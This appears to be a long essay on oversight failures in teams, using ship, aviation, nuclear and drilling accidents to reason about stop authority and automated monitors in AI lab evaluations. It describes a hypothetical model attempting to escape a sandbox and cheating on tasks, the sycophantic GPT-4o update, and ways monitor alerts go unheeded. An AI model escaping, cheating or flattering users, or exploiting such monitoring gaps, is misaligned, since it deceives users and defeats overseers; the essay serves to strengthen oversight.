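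This case is poor evidence for diffusion of responsibility. The helmsman reported the problem at once, and the captain responded. The Navy found that nobody on the bridge understood what was happening to the ship, so none of the ten knew the answer and was waiting for a colleague to give it. The senior people added supervision when the team needed knowledge of the console. A larger team with specialist ship-handling qualifications was due at six o'clock, 40 minutes after the ship had entered the busy channel.

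Much of what else went wrong involved the equipment. The NTSB found that the crew were running the steering in a backup mode that let one seat take control without the other's agreement. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, reports that the NTSB also criticised the touch-screen design, and that the Navy decided to replace it with mechanical controls. There was also a gap in training. In a commentary on the NTSB's investigation, Soule points out that the ship's qualification standard didn't require sailors to show that they could transfer control between stations, and that it remains unclear who transferred the steering. The captain's order gave each sailor a task, but it didn't include a hand-over that both of them knew how to carry out and could confirm aloud.

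Twenty-eight years earlier, the captain of a passenger jet had divided the controls in a similar way and saved many lives. On 19 July 1989, a disc in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst over Iowa. The fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots' control wheels no longer moved anything. They could influence the aircraft only through the two remaining engines, giving one more thrust than the other to turn and changing both to climb or descend.

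Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help. The captain, Al Haynes, first sent him back to look at the wings through a cabin window, then asked him to work the throttles. Fitch knelt between the pilots' seats with a lever in each hand while Haynes and the first officer told him what they needed. The flight engineer handled checklists and radio calls to the airline's maintenance staff. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

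In its 1990 report, the NTSB praised the crew's performance as far beyond reasonable expectations. The board had also asked other pilots to try the same landing in a simulator, and it concluded that airlines couldn't usefully train crews for it because where and how fast the aircraft touched down depended largely on chance. Haynes gave much of the credit to training that had taught captains to draw on everyone in the cockpit.

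Both captains gave the throttles to a second person, with about equally simple orders. Everyone in the cockpit could see that Fitch held the two metal levers, whereas on the *McCain* control passed between seats through a screen. The comparison slightly favors the airline crew, because the control wheels on Flight 232 no longer worked and Fitch didn't have to coordinate the throttles with them. But an AI laboratory's controls are much more like the ship's. If the engineer gives the security engineer control of the sandboxes' network rules in the middle of an evaluation, the security engineer may also get the right to restart tasks, and neither may notice until both try to use it.

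### More than a hundred alarms

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open on the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but it made the valve appear closed. The water level in one part of the system looked high, so the operators, trained to fear overfilling it, cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically.

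The most important mistake at Three Mile Island lasted for the first two hours and 22 minutes, when only a handful of people were dealing with the problem. By the time the plant declared a general emergency that morning, the core was badly damaged. Dozens of people eventually filled the control room, and some wore respirators for part of the day because of airborne radioactivity, which made it harder to talk. The timing doesn't support crowding as a cause of the accident, though people often cite Three Mile Island as an example of a crowd getting in the way.

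Those few people are a better example of dependence, because the operators, their foreman and the shift supervisor had similar training and looked at the same misleading light. Another person with the same training might have helped very little. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room.

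At 6:22 somebody closed a second valve behind the stuck one and stopped the leak. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but said on another occasion that the crew had run out of other ideas. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer recalled asking about the valve by telephone. The Kemeny commission did not settle whose idea it was. If the incoming supervisor did suggest it, then a newcomer who hadn't spent two hours believing the light caught what the original crew had missed, which is the strongest point for the rival view.

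An aircraft crew faced a comparable flood of warnings on 4 November 2010. Minutes after Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst and sent fragments through the wing, damaging wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic systems. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because one senior captain was assessing the captain on a routine flight and another was supervising the assessor.

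The two additional men's job was to watch and judge until the engine failed, when they became extra crew. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, kept command and flew the aircraft, while the first officer worked through the computer's fault messages, which took about 50 minutes. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. The two assessors helped to calculate whether the heavy, damaged aircraft could stop on the runway. The software returned no result at first, and they reworked the inputs until it showed a margin of about 100 metres. The aircraft stopped with slightly more than that to spare, and none of the 469 people aboard was hurt.

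The official Australian investigation concentrated on the engine, and its findings don't show how two or three pilots would have managed. But two people who outranked or assessed the captain were able to be in the cockpit without taking over from him the way the captain of the *Greeneville* did from his officer of the deck. The work was also easy to divide. One pilot could calculate the landing distance without using the controls, and a colleague could check the result. At Three Mile Island there were no such separate jobs to share, because everything depended on one diagnosis that everybody had got wrong.

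### Nineteen people and two helicopters

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that helps direct other aircraft, was watching the area with a crew of 19. Its controllers had spoken to the helicopter crews that morning and had seen the helicopters on their screens, but nobody on the AWACS told the fighter pilots that the helicopters were American.

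Scott Snook, an army officer who taught at West Point, examined the crew's inaction in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The formal roles were clear. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone, another handled aircraft inside it, and a senior director supervised both. The helicopters flew into the zone but stayed on the first controller's radio frequency, as they usually did. The first controller could regard them as outside his area, while the second had never spoken to them. When the helicopters disappeared behind mountains, another crew member put an arrow on the senior director's screen at their last position. The director didn't acknowledge it, and the system removed it after a minute.

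The crew was flying its first mission of that deployment, so experienced instructors had come along to help. They were available to answer questions, which left it unclear whether they should also raise issues nobody had asked about. A new controller could easily have taken their silence as approval.

Drawing directly on Darley and Latané, Snook argues that so many people shared some responsibility for the helicopters that no individual felt it was up to him to act. The case supports this explanation better than the *Greeneville* does, because the crew together had the relevant information, several of them had the standing to speak on the radio, and no dominant captain had told them all was well. Afterwards, they disagreed about who had been responsible for tracking the helicopters. The Air Force court-martialled only the senior director, and the court acquitted him.

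Role ambiguity could explain the silence without any diffusion of responsibility. A controller who thinks that helicopters aren't part of his job would stay silent even in a crew of three. Unlike the seizure experiment, the AWACS flight can't be rerun with fewer people. The crew also had only about eight minutes between the fighters' first radar contact and the missiles. Snook had to infer what they felt from testimony that some of them gave while facing possible punishment.

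The AWACS crew's silence also explains the failure of only one of several safeguards. The Air Force's investigation found that the fighter pilots had misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi, that the electronic identification had not worked, and that commanders had never properly integrated the Army's helicopter flights with the Air Force's operations. The lead pilot asked his wingman for a second opinion. The wingman flew past and radioed "tally two", meaning he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were hostile. The exchange was a primed check like those nurses make, except that the wingman had not actually agreed.

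Navy investigators have found crews in which people did notice mistakes but said too little. The destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a cargo ship two months before the *McCain*'s accident, and seven sailors died. The U.S. Navy found that, on several occasions, members of the watch recognised wrong information or a colleague's mistake and didn't forcefully correct it. About eight minutes before the collision, one junior officer did recommend slowing down, but the officer of the deck replied that this would complicate the picture of nearby ships. U.S. Fleet Forces Command was still reporting "a lack of forceful backup" after the cruiser *Gettysburg* was involved in the loss of an American fighter to friendly fire in December 2024. The phrase describes what people failed to do but not why, and it is equally consistent with diffusion of responsibility, deference and uncertainty.

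### Harm and help compared

| Case | Who was added | Their task | Error missed or caught | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Greeneville* | Guests and a senior escort | None in running the submarine | Crew missed a nearby ship | Haste and deference, with some diffusion and crowding |
| *John S. McCain* | A second operator, plus supervisors | Throttles, without a practised hand-over | Crew missed that the steering had moved | Confusion and poor equipment |
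| Three Mile Island | An incoming supervisor, then dozens of staff | Unclear at first | A newcomer may have caught the open valve | A shared misreading, with crowding later |
| Black Hawks | Instructors, in a crew of 19 | Advice to a new crew | Crew missed the threat to the helicopters | Role ambiguity and probably diffusion |
| United 232 | An off-duty instructor | Working the throttles | He helped to control a damaged aircraft | A skilled person with one clear task |
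| Qantas 32 | Two senior captains | Assessment, then calculations | They helped to establish that the aircraft could stop | Separate tasks under one captain |

The two rescues involved qualified people with specific work to do, while the *Greeneville*'s guests had neither qualifications nor specific work. But a clear task didn't prevent the *McCain* accident, where the second operator was a sailor whose task was plainly stated, and expertise didn't protect the AWACS crew. Across the six cases, a clear task seems to help when the person also has the right information and the team can see who controls what.

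A more serious problem with the comparison is that both airline crews knew they had an emergency, since an engine had just exploded, while nobody on the *Greeneville* or the AWACS realised that anything was wrong until it was too late. Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect weakens when danger is obvious, so the pilots might have cooperated well even with vaguer roles. They were also recovering from a failure, whereas someone reading an evaluation's network log has to detect one. The two rescues are discouraging about detection, because United's inspectors had missed a crack in the engine disc at an overhaul the year before, and the faulty oil pipe that destroyed the Qantas engine had passed the manufacturer's checks.

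Accident reports also overstate how often additional people fail. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 voyages, half of them with an extra officer on the bridge, and on 20 voyages in each half the crew makes a mistake that will cause a collision unless an extra officer catches it. If the extra officers catch 15 of their 20, investigators will write 25 reports, and five of those will involve an extra officer. Someone who reads only those five will see the extra officer fail every time, although extra officers prevented three-quarters of the collisions on their voyages. Accounts of rescues have the opposite bias, because an off-duty pilot who offers to help and makes no difference is unlikely to get much attention.

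The *Greeneville* collision alone cannot show whether guests raise the risk of an accident. That would require comparing cruises with and without guests, including all those on which nothing happened. According to Nathman and colleagues, the Pacific submarine force had taken civilians to sea 104 times in the two previous years and commonly showed them an emergency surfacing. The fire control technician told the NTSB that on numerous earlier cruises he had never kept up the paper plot while civilians were in the control room. He had apparently done this without harm, though the omission looks damning after a collision.

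Hindsight also makes the roles look clearer than they were. Once investigators know that the *Ehime Maru* was the ship that was hit, every sailor who saw it on a screen seems to have had an obvious duty to mention it. At the time it was one of three contacts, and the person who worried most about a close ship was wrong about what he had seen. Investigators can also disagree about the same events. The Navy's summary of the *McCain* collision emphasised the sailors' mistakes and their poor knowledge of the controls, while the NTSB named the Navy's lack of oversight as the probable cause. The account a reader starts from affects whether they want better sailors on the bridge or ask why the Navy had certified a crew that couldn't move the throttles from one seat to the next.

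## Who is in charge and who may stop the procedure

Before the *Fitzgerald*'s collision, a junior officer noticed a danger and recommended slowing down, but had no authority to slow the ship. People often use "speaking up" to cover noticing a fault, reporting it and having the authority to stop the procedure, although these are three separate things.

A person can recognise a problem, speak up about it or have the authority to stop the run without being able to do the other two. In the laboratory at two in the morning, the safety researcher may recognise the odd request as an escape attempt but keep it to herself, and she may have no authority to stop the run. The outside evaluator may read an alert aloud without knowing whether it matters. The head of research, who could cancel the evaluation with one message, is asleep. The run continues, even though the three of them together could have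 stopped it.

Stop authority is the recognised right to halt a procedure without first getting permission. Recognition matters because anybody in the room can physically pull out a cable, but people hold back when they don't know whether their colleagues will treat this as part of the job or as sabotage. The person in charge, the one named individual who answers for the procedure while it runs, can normally stop it too. But that person usually also wants to finish it, which is a good reason to give somebody else the same right.

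### The pilot who isn't flying

Airlines divide the work between a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path, and a pilot monitoring, who watches the pilot flying and handles much of the other work. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles on alternate flights, but the captain stays in command. About half the time, therefore, a first officer has to watch and correct a superior. Many airlines let either pilot call for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. This is about as close to stop authority as a pilot can get in flight.

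The best-known figures on monitoring failures come from the NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994). It covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions were a cause or a contributing factor. Investigators identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures by one crew member to catch another's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 19 accidents, such a failure followed the last mistake that investigators considered a cause, often at the crew's last chance to avoid the crash.

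The NTSB could not tell whether the monitoring pilots had missed the errors or had noticed them and kept quiet. A pilot who misses an error may need fewer distractions, while one who keeps quiet may need a captain who welcomes questions. Like other accident studies, this one leaves out the flights on which the first officer spoke up and prevented a crash.

Some indirect evidence suggests that silence was part of the problem. The monitoring pilots failed to challenge 28 of 51 bad tactical decisions, such as continuing a poor approach, but only 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as leaving a checklist unfinished. Bad decisions may be harder to recognise, but the NTSB also suggests that a first officer who questions a decision may seem to be challenging the captain's authority, whereas a switch in the wrong position is not open to dispute.

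Most of the unchallenged decisions (20 of 28) were omissions, typically a captain's failure to go around. There is no obvious moment to object to an omission, so the first officer can keep waiting a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act. Letting an evaluation continue is also an omission, so the four people who see the request in the network log at two o'clock have no obvious moment to object either.

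Captains were flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. Even among the 15 accidents that the NTSB considered least biased in this respect, the captain was flying in 13. If captains fly half of all flights, they would be flying in 13 or more of the 15 accidents by chance less than one time in 200. The investigators nevertheless drew no conclusion from this. Rank may make captains harder to correct, but a NASA simulator experiment suggests another explanation, since captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying.

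### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. It had a captain and two copilots so that they could take turns resting. The French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) reconstructs what happened.

The captain left the cockpit about eight minutes before the emergency. Before the second copilot arrived, he had implicitly chosen the first, who was flying from the right-hand seat, as his replacement. He stayed for the briefing between the two but did not say in front of both who would be in charge. The second copilot was much more experienced than the first and also held a management position at the airline. He had about three times as much experience of the aircraft and of South American routes as the captain.

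Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told him to descend. The BEA thought these instructions imprecise but sufficient for the moment. The pilot flying agreed to descend but didn't lower the nose enough. Meanwhile, the monitoring pilot went back to diagnosing the fault and tried to call the captain.

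The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft had stalled, meaning that the wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. Shortly before the captain returned, the monitoring pilot had announced that he was taking the controls, but the pilot flying immediately took them back, and investigators could not explain why. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after the captain came in.

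The BEA's final report found that the roles had probably seemed clear to both copilots, because the airline's manual had the relief captain fly from the right-hand seat. This considerably qualified a BEA statement, quoted by FlightGlobal, that the copilots' poor teamwork might have resulted from the "absence of a clear attribution of roles". Investigators found no fault in the captain's hand-over whose correction would have changed what followed. They were more concerned that he had put the less experienced copilot in charge, and that leadership then passed to the senior copilot without a formal transfer. Neither copilot had been trained to work as a crew without a captain.

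Clearer authority might have helped the monitoring pilot keep the controls, but somebody still had to recognise the stall and push the nose down. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and none of the three pilots mentioned it. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and said so, and he briefly took control, but he never seems to have understood that the plane had stalled.

In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed a lower court's decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) announced that it would appeal. The judgment concerns the companies' blame for the deaths and does not settle which copilot had the duty to take over.

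### Tests that reactor crews rarely run

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during an unusual test of its electrical supply. The plan called for a power level of 700 to 1,000 megawatts, but power fell almost to zero during the preparations, and the operators could raise it only to about 200 megawatts. The deputy chief engineer supervising the test didn't treat the shortfall as a reason to stop, and he went ahead.

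In 1991 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island, issued guidance (SOER 91-1) on tests and other operations that a plant seldom performs. Under it, plants name a senior manager to oversee the test, brief everyone involved, and write down termination criteria, the conditions under which the crew must abandon the test. The manager doesn't take over the controls, and the licensed operators keep their authority to shut down the reactor.

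The US Department of Energy's *Infrequently Performed Tests or Evolutions* (1993) asks for similar preparation at the department's own facilities. The briefing must cover what could go wrong and what the crew would do about it. The supervisor of the operating crew must also verify that someone has reviewed and approved anything outside normal procedures. One plant's rules seem to divide authority further. According to Salem Study System's *Evaluation of Special Tests or Evolutions*, a set of draft notes for exam candidates, a senior manager makes sure that staff screen proposed activities for risk, but the managers of the operating shift decide whether the test goes ahead.

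Written criteria make an omission easier to challenge. An operator who sees power pass the agreed limit knows when to speak, and doesn't have to decide whether the situation is bad enough to contradict a superior, because the superior has already agreed on what should happen.

The crew still have to know the criteria for stopping. Lochbaum (2016), in *Problems with “Infrequently Performed Tests” at Nuclear Plants*, describes a 2003 shutdown at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey. The crew were using a slow, unusual method when a valve opened unexpectedly. Cool water rushed into the reactor, and its power rose from 6.5 to 13.5 per cent of full power in 25 seconds. The procedure required the crew to press two buttons that would shut the reactor down at once. But their briefing had skipped the part about what to do if something went wrong, so they waited for the surge to pass and carried on.

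A rehearsal can have the same gap. In 2011, workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut practised a turbine test several times in a simulator, each with a checker who held the written procedure. In the real test, one worker turned three switches the wrong way. The checkers didn't catch the mistakes, and reactor power rose by nearly 8 per cent. Lochbaum points out that nobody had made a mistake in the rehearsals, so the checkers had never practised catching one. He recommends that workers deliberately reach for the wrong switch in rehearsals. He also believes that the rules for infrequent tests have reduced errors overall, although nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

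### An officer who can only end the flight

At a rocket launch, someone who has no part in running the flight can have the authority to stop it. At Cape Canaveral, the launch company or NASA prepares and flies the rocket, while a range safety officer works for the military organisation that operates the launch site. Before the launch, safety staff calculate how far the rocket can stray before falling debris would endanger people. If the rocket crosses those limits, the officer sends a command that destroys it. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and the range safety officer blew them up about 110 seconds after lift-off.

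The officer can't steer or repair the rocket and isn't responsible for the mission's success, and therefore has much less reason than the launch director to hope that a strange reading is harmless. The officer also doesn't need to know why the rocket is off course, only where it is and where the pieces would land.

The authority is narrow, however. In August 2021, a small rocket built by the company Astra lost an engine just after lift-off in Alaska and slid sideways from the launch pad before it began to climb. The flight had visibly gone wrong, but it continued for about two and a half minutes, until the rocket left its permitted path and safety staff, whose job was to protect people on the ground, ordered the engines to shut down. A laboratory officer with an equally narrow job might stop a run as soon as a sandbox reached the open internet, but let it continue all night if the model was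 cheating on every task.

A limit is also easier to set for a rocket than for an AI model. A computer can predict where debris will fall, but there is no similar calculation for whether a model is trying to escape. By the time a rocket crosses its limit, the mission has usually failed, so little is lost by destroying it. But someone who stops an evaluation because of one odd request may be stopping one that was working well.

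### "Anyone may stop the work"

Many companies in dangerous industries give everyone the authority to stop work. Transocean, which owned the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, told its workers that they each had the right and the duty to interrupt an unsafe job. On the evening of 20 April 2010, while the rig was finishing an exploratory oil well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, oil and gas burst up the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

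Hours earlier, the crew had run a negative-pressure test to find out whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well, closes the well and watches the pressure. The well is probably sealed if the pressure stays at zero, but if it rises, something is leaking in.

The crew let the pressure out of the drill pipe several times, but it climbed back each time, finally to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. They then measured the pressure in a second, smaller pipe. The readings should have matched because both pipes were supposed to connect to the same space, but the second pipe showed no pressure, and nothing flowed from it for half an hour. A colleague later recalled that one supervisor was convinced something was wrong, but his shift ended. According to BP's two representatives on the rig, a second supervisor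 explained the high reading as a harmless "bladder effect" caused by heavy fluid above the well. The second supervisor died in the explosion and could not give his own account. Experts later told the presidential commission on the disaster that no such effect could explain the reading.

BP's representatives accepted the test, and the crew began replacing the heavy fluid that had been holding the oil and gas down. Shortly before nine o'clock, one of the representatives described the readings to a BP engineer in Houston. According to notes from BP's investigation, the engineer replied that the two pressures could not differ like that in a properly arranged test. The representative said he was satisfied, and the work continued.

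In this case, workers needed more than the right to stop dangerous work. Several people noticed the reading and at least two questioned it, but that right was of little use once the people making the decision had persuaded themselves that the well was safe. Work had already paused for the test, so the crucial decision was whether to go on, and for that the crew needed an agreed way to interpret the result. The presidential commission found that neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for performing or interpreting the test, and that BP and Transocean had none of their own. A written rule that any lasting pressure in the drill pipe meant the test had failed might have kept the heavy fluid in the well.

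Fear may also have played a part. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier, 46 per cent thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. The survey shows that a company can formally give everyone a right that many of them doubt is safe to use, but we can't tell from it whether fear kept anyone silent about this test.

### When everyone waits

When everyone has the right to stop a run, that right may go unused even if they all understand the danger. The German sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the four people in the laboratory all know that the run must stop. Whoever stops it takes on a personal burden *c*, such as an unpleasant conversation about a delayed launch. If nobody does, each of them suffers a larger loss *b*.

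Anyone who waits suffers the loss only if all the others wait too. If each person waits with probability *q*, and there are *n* people, that happens with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. People are indifferent between acting and waiting when the costs are equal:

*c* = *b* × *q*ⁿ⁻¹, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

If stopping the run is a tenth as bad as failing to stop it, a person working alone will always stop it. With two people, each waits 10 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in 1 per cent of cases. With four, each waits about 46 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in nearly 5 per cent of cases. With ten, nobody acts in about 8 per cent. In this model, adding people makes a stop less likely, even though they all recognise the danger and decide independently.

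Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith tested the model in laboratory games in 2017 and found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the model predicts. But larger groups were less likely than small ones to end up with no volunteer, which contradicts the model. The model therefore offers a plausible explanation for why each person might wait, but it isn't good evidence that four people with stop authority are worse than one.

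Diekmann's game also has solutions in which one particular person always acts and the others rely on it. A team can choose that person by giving one member the authority to stop the procedure. But that member may be absent, as the captain of Air France 447 was when the autopilot disconnected, or wrong, as the captain of the *Greeneville* was about the ships around him. The member may also be under pressure, like the managers who dropped their objection to launching *Challenger*. If nobody else may stop the procedure, any one of these problems is enough to let it continue.

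One person can have the duty to stop a run on stated conditions while everyone else keeps the right to stop it. The others may then leave it to that person, but this is less of a problem if they lose little by stopping the run. In Diekmann's model, the chance that none of four people acts is nearly 5 per cent if each would lose a tenth as much by acting as they would if nobody acted, and about 0.2 per cent if they would lose a hundredth as much. Pausing one sandbox for ten minutes disrupts much less work than cancelling a night's evaluation, so people should be more willing to do it. They will also pause more runs that turn out to be fine.

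Toyota's car factories have long used a stop of this kind that is easy to trigger. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which sets off a light and a sound to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then stops unless the team leader has decided it can continue. The worker only needs to notice something and signal it. If the leader is busy or unsure, the line stops by default, whereas an evaluation normally continues until somebody intervenes.

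### A model that felt "slightly off"

People at AI laboratories also have to decide, after testing a model, whether to stop its release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a training change that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, since people tend to like agreement.

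Before the launch, experienced staff had talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, though, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The company finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

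The software developer Simon Willison (2025) concluded that the company had trusted automated tests and user trials over its expert testers. He is right about the outcome, but the testers hadn't clearly identified the fault. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing that risk for some time. The checks before deployment didn't include a test for it either. It is also hard to judge how strong the warning was without knowing how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out fine.

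The testers noticed something and reported it, but their impressions didn't have the same standing as other results. At the time, a model could fail certain safety tests and have its launch blocked, while the company used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals, even when the numbers looked good. (Its rules on pausing evaluations came later, in 2026.)

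This change gives testers a recognised reason to object, but it is less precise than a nuclear plant's termination criteria. Plant operators can check whether power has passed a limit, but two people can easily disagree about whether a model feels wrong enough to delay its release. OpenAI committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, but doesn't specify in its account who gives that approval or whether a tester can withhold it. A tester without that authority who had the same doubt about a later model would still have to persuade someone else to stop the launch.

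## When the added checker is an automated monitor

An alert-only monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads what a model writes and does during a run and sends an alert when something looks wrong. It can read every line of two hundred transcripts overnight, which no person could, but somebody still has to decide what the alert means and whether to stop the run. The monitor is in much the same position as the staff who found GPT-4o "slightly off" and could report a doubt but couldn't stop the launch.

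### From the alert to a person

Suppose the laboratory adds a monitor to the hacking evaluation. For each sandbox, the monitor receives the model's written reasoning and commands, the network log, and a description of what the test permits. It scores how suspicious each stretch of activity looks. If the score passes the engineer's threshold, the monitor posts an alert with a short summary and a link to the transcript. A person then dismisses the alert, investigates further or pauses the sandbox.

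At two o'clock, one sandbox requests the unlisted address. The case can still get lost in at least three ways:

- The score stays below the threshold, so there is no alert. The security engineer stopped comparing requests with the list when the laboratory installed the monitor, and he takes its silence as an all-clear.
- The alert appears in a channel that sixteen people read, and each of them can see that fifteen others have it too. (OpenAI, which had an alert on 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, later adopted rules for paging staff.)
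- The alert goes to one person on call, who missed the conversation at nine o'clock and doesn't have the list of permitted addresses. The summary mentions an attempt to reach an outside server, as half of the night's harmless alerts do, and he closes it.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* holds that a program can have tasks but not duties. If that is right, a person has to have the duty at each of these points. In all three versions of the night, the people involved could reasonably think the duty wasn't theirs.

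### Watching less because a program is watching

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's bad advice even though better evidence is available.

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave bad advice on six others.

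| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave bad advice | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is the total minus the other averages.) Students with the aid did better overall, but they missed about 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed, so the aid's advantage would disappear if each of those 12 mattered 1.8 times as much as an ordinary event. A laboratory's monitor will probably be best at flagging the faults its designers thought of, and the faults it misses could easily be more than 1.8 times as serious as those it catches.

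On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Warning staff that a monitor is imperfect may therefore not be enough to keep them looking.

Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the map and gauges. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The question measures felt responsibility more directly than anything in the seizure experiment, and the correlations suggest that people can leave a job to a program much as they leave it to a colleague. But the students answered after the task, and those who had relied on the aid might have said this to explain their mistakes.

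Automated suggestions can mislead professionals too. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from about 80 to 20 per cent.

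People find it harder to notice when an automated monitor misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm, which at least gives them a reason to look. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants supervised three automated displays that were right 70, 85 or 95 per cent of the time. They failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when they were busy. The displays' reliability made little difference to how well participants detected failures, so a laboratory shouldn't expect staff to watch a less reliable monitor more closely.

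Bad advice may be easier to deal with. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each was. On average, the students didn't favor the computer, and they mostly chose the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people who follow bad advice in the simulator have usually failed to check the other evidence, rather than checking it and trusting the computer more. Weighing evidence is easier in a written scenario than on a moving display. Still, an alert could show the network request next to the list of permitted addresses, with the monitor's record of false alarms below, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for this evidence.

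### A second person at the screen

Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces overreliance on an automated monitor. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and having a second person made no significant difference.

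That average is a miss rate of about 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, together they would miss about 10 per cent, or 0.6 of the six events. The experiment should probably have detected an improvement that large. But the result doesn't show why the co-pilots added so little. They may have left the watching to the aid or to the pilot, or they may have been busy doing multiplication.

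Training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. When Skitka's team explained both kinds and how to prevent them, students followed bad advice an average of 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Displaying the word "Verify" with each recommendation had no effect on either kind of error.

In a companion experiment published in 2001, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias also persisted when two professional pilots flew together. Skitka points out that this study had no pilots flying alone, so any comparison with single pilots has to rely on other studies. The experiment is therefore better evidence that two professionals can both miss an automation failure than that the second one adds nothing.

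Unlike the work above, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured how carefully each person checked. The 36 participants had three tasks modelled on those in a chemical plant's control room. One was to supervise a program that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. Participants had to click on two measurements to verify a diagnosis, so the computer recorded every check. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this task. Others believed they shared it with the person at the next desk, whom they couldn't see or talk to, and that the experimenters would evaluate them only as a team.

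Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Together, a pair covered 125 on average, counting any that at least one partner checked. Because 125 was not significantly more than 112, Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. With only 36 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a real gain of 13 diagnoses. The evidence that pairs were inefficient is clearer, since two people made about 169 checks to cover 125 diagnoses.

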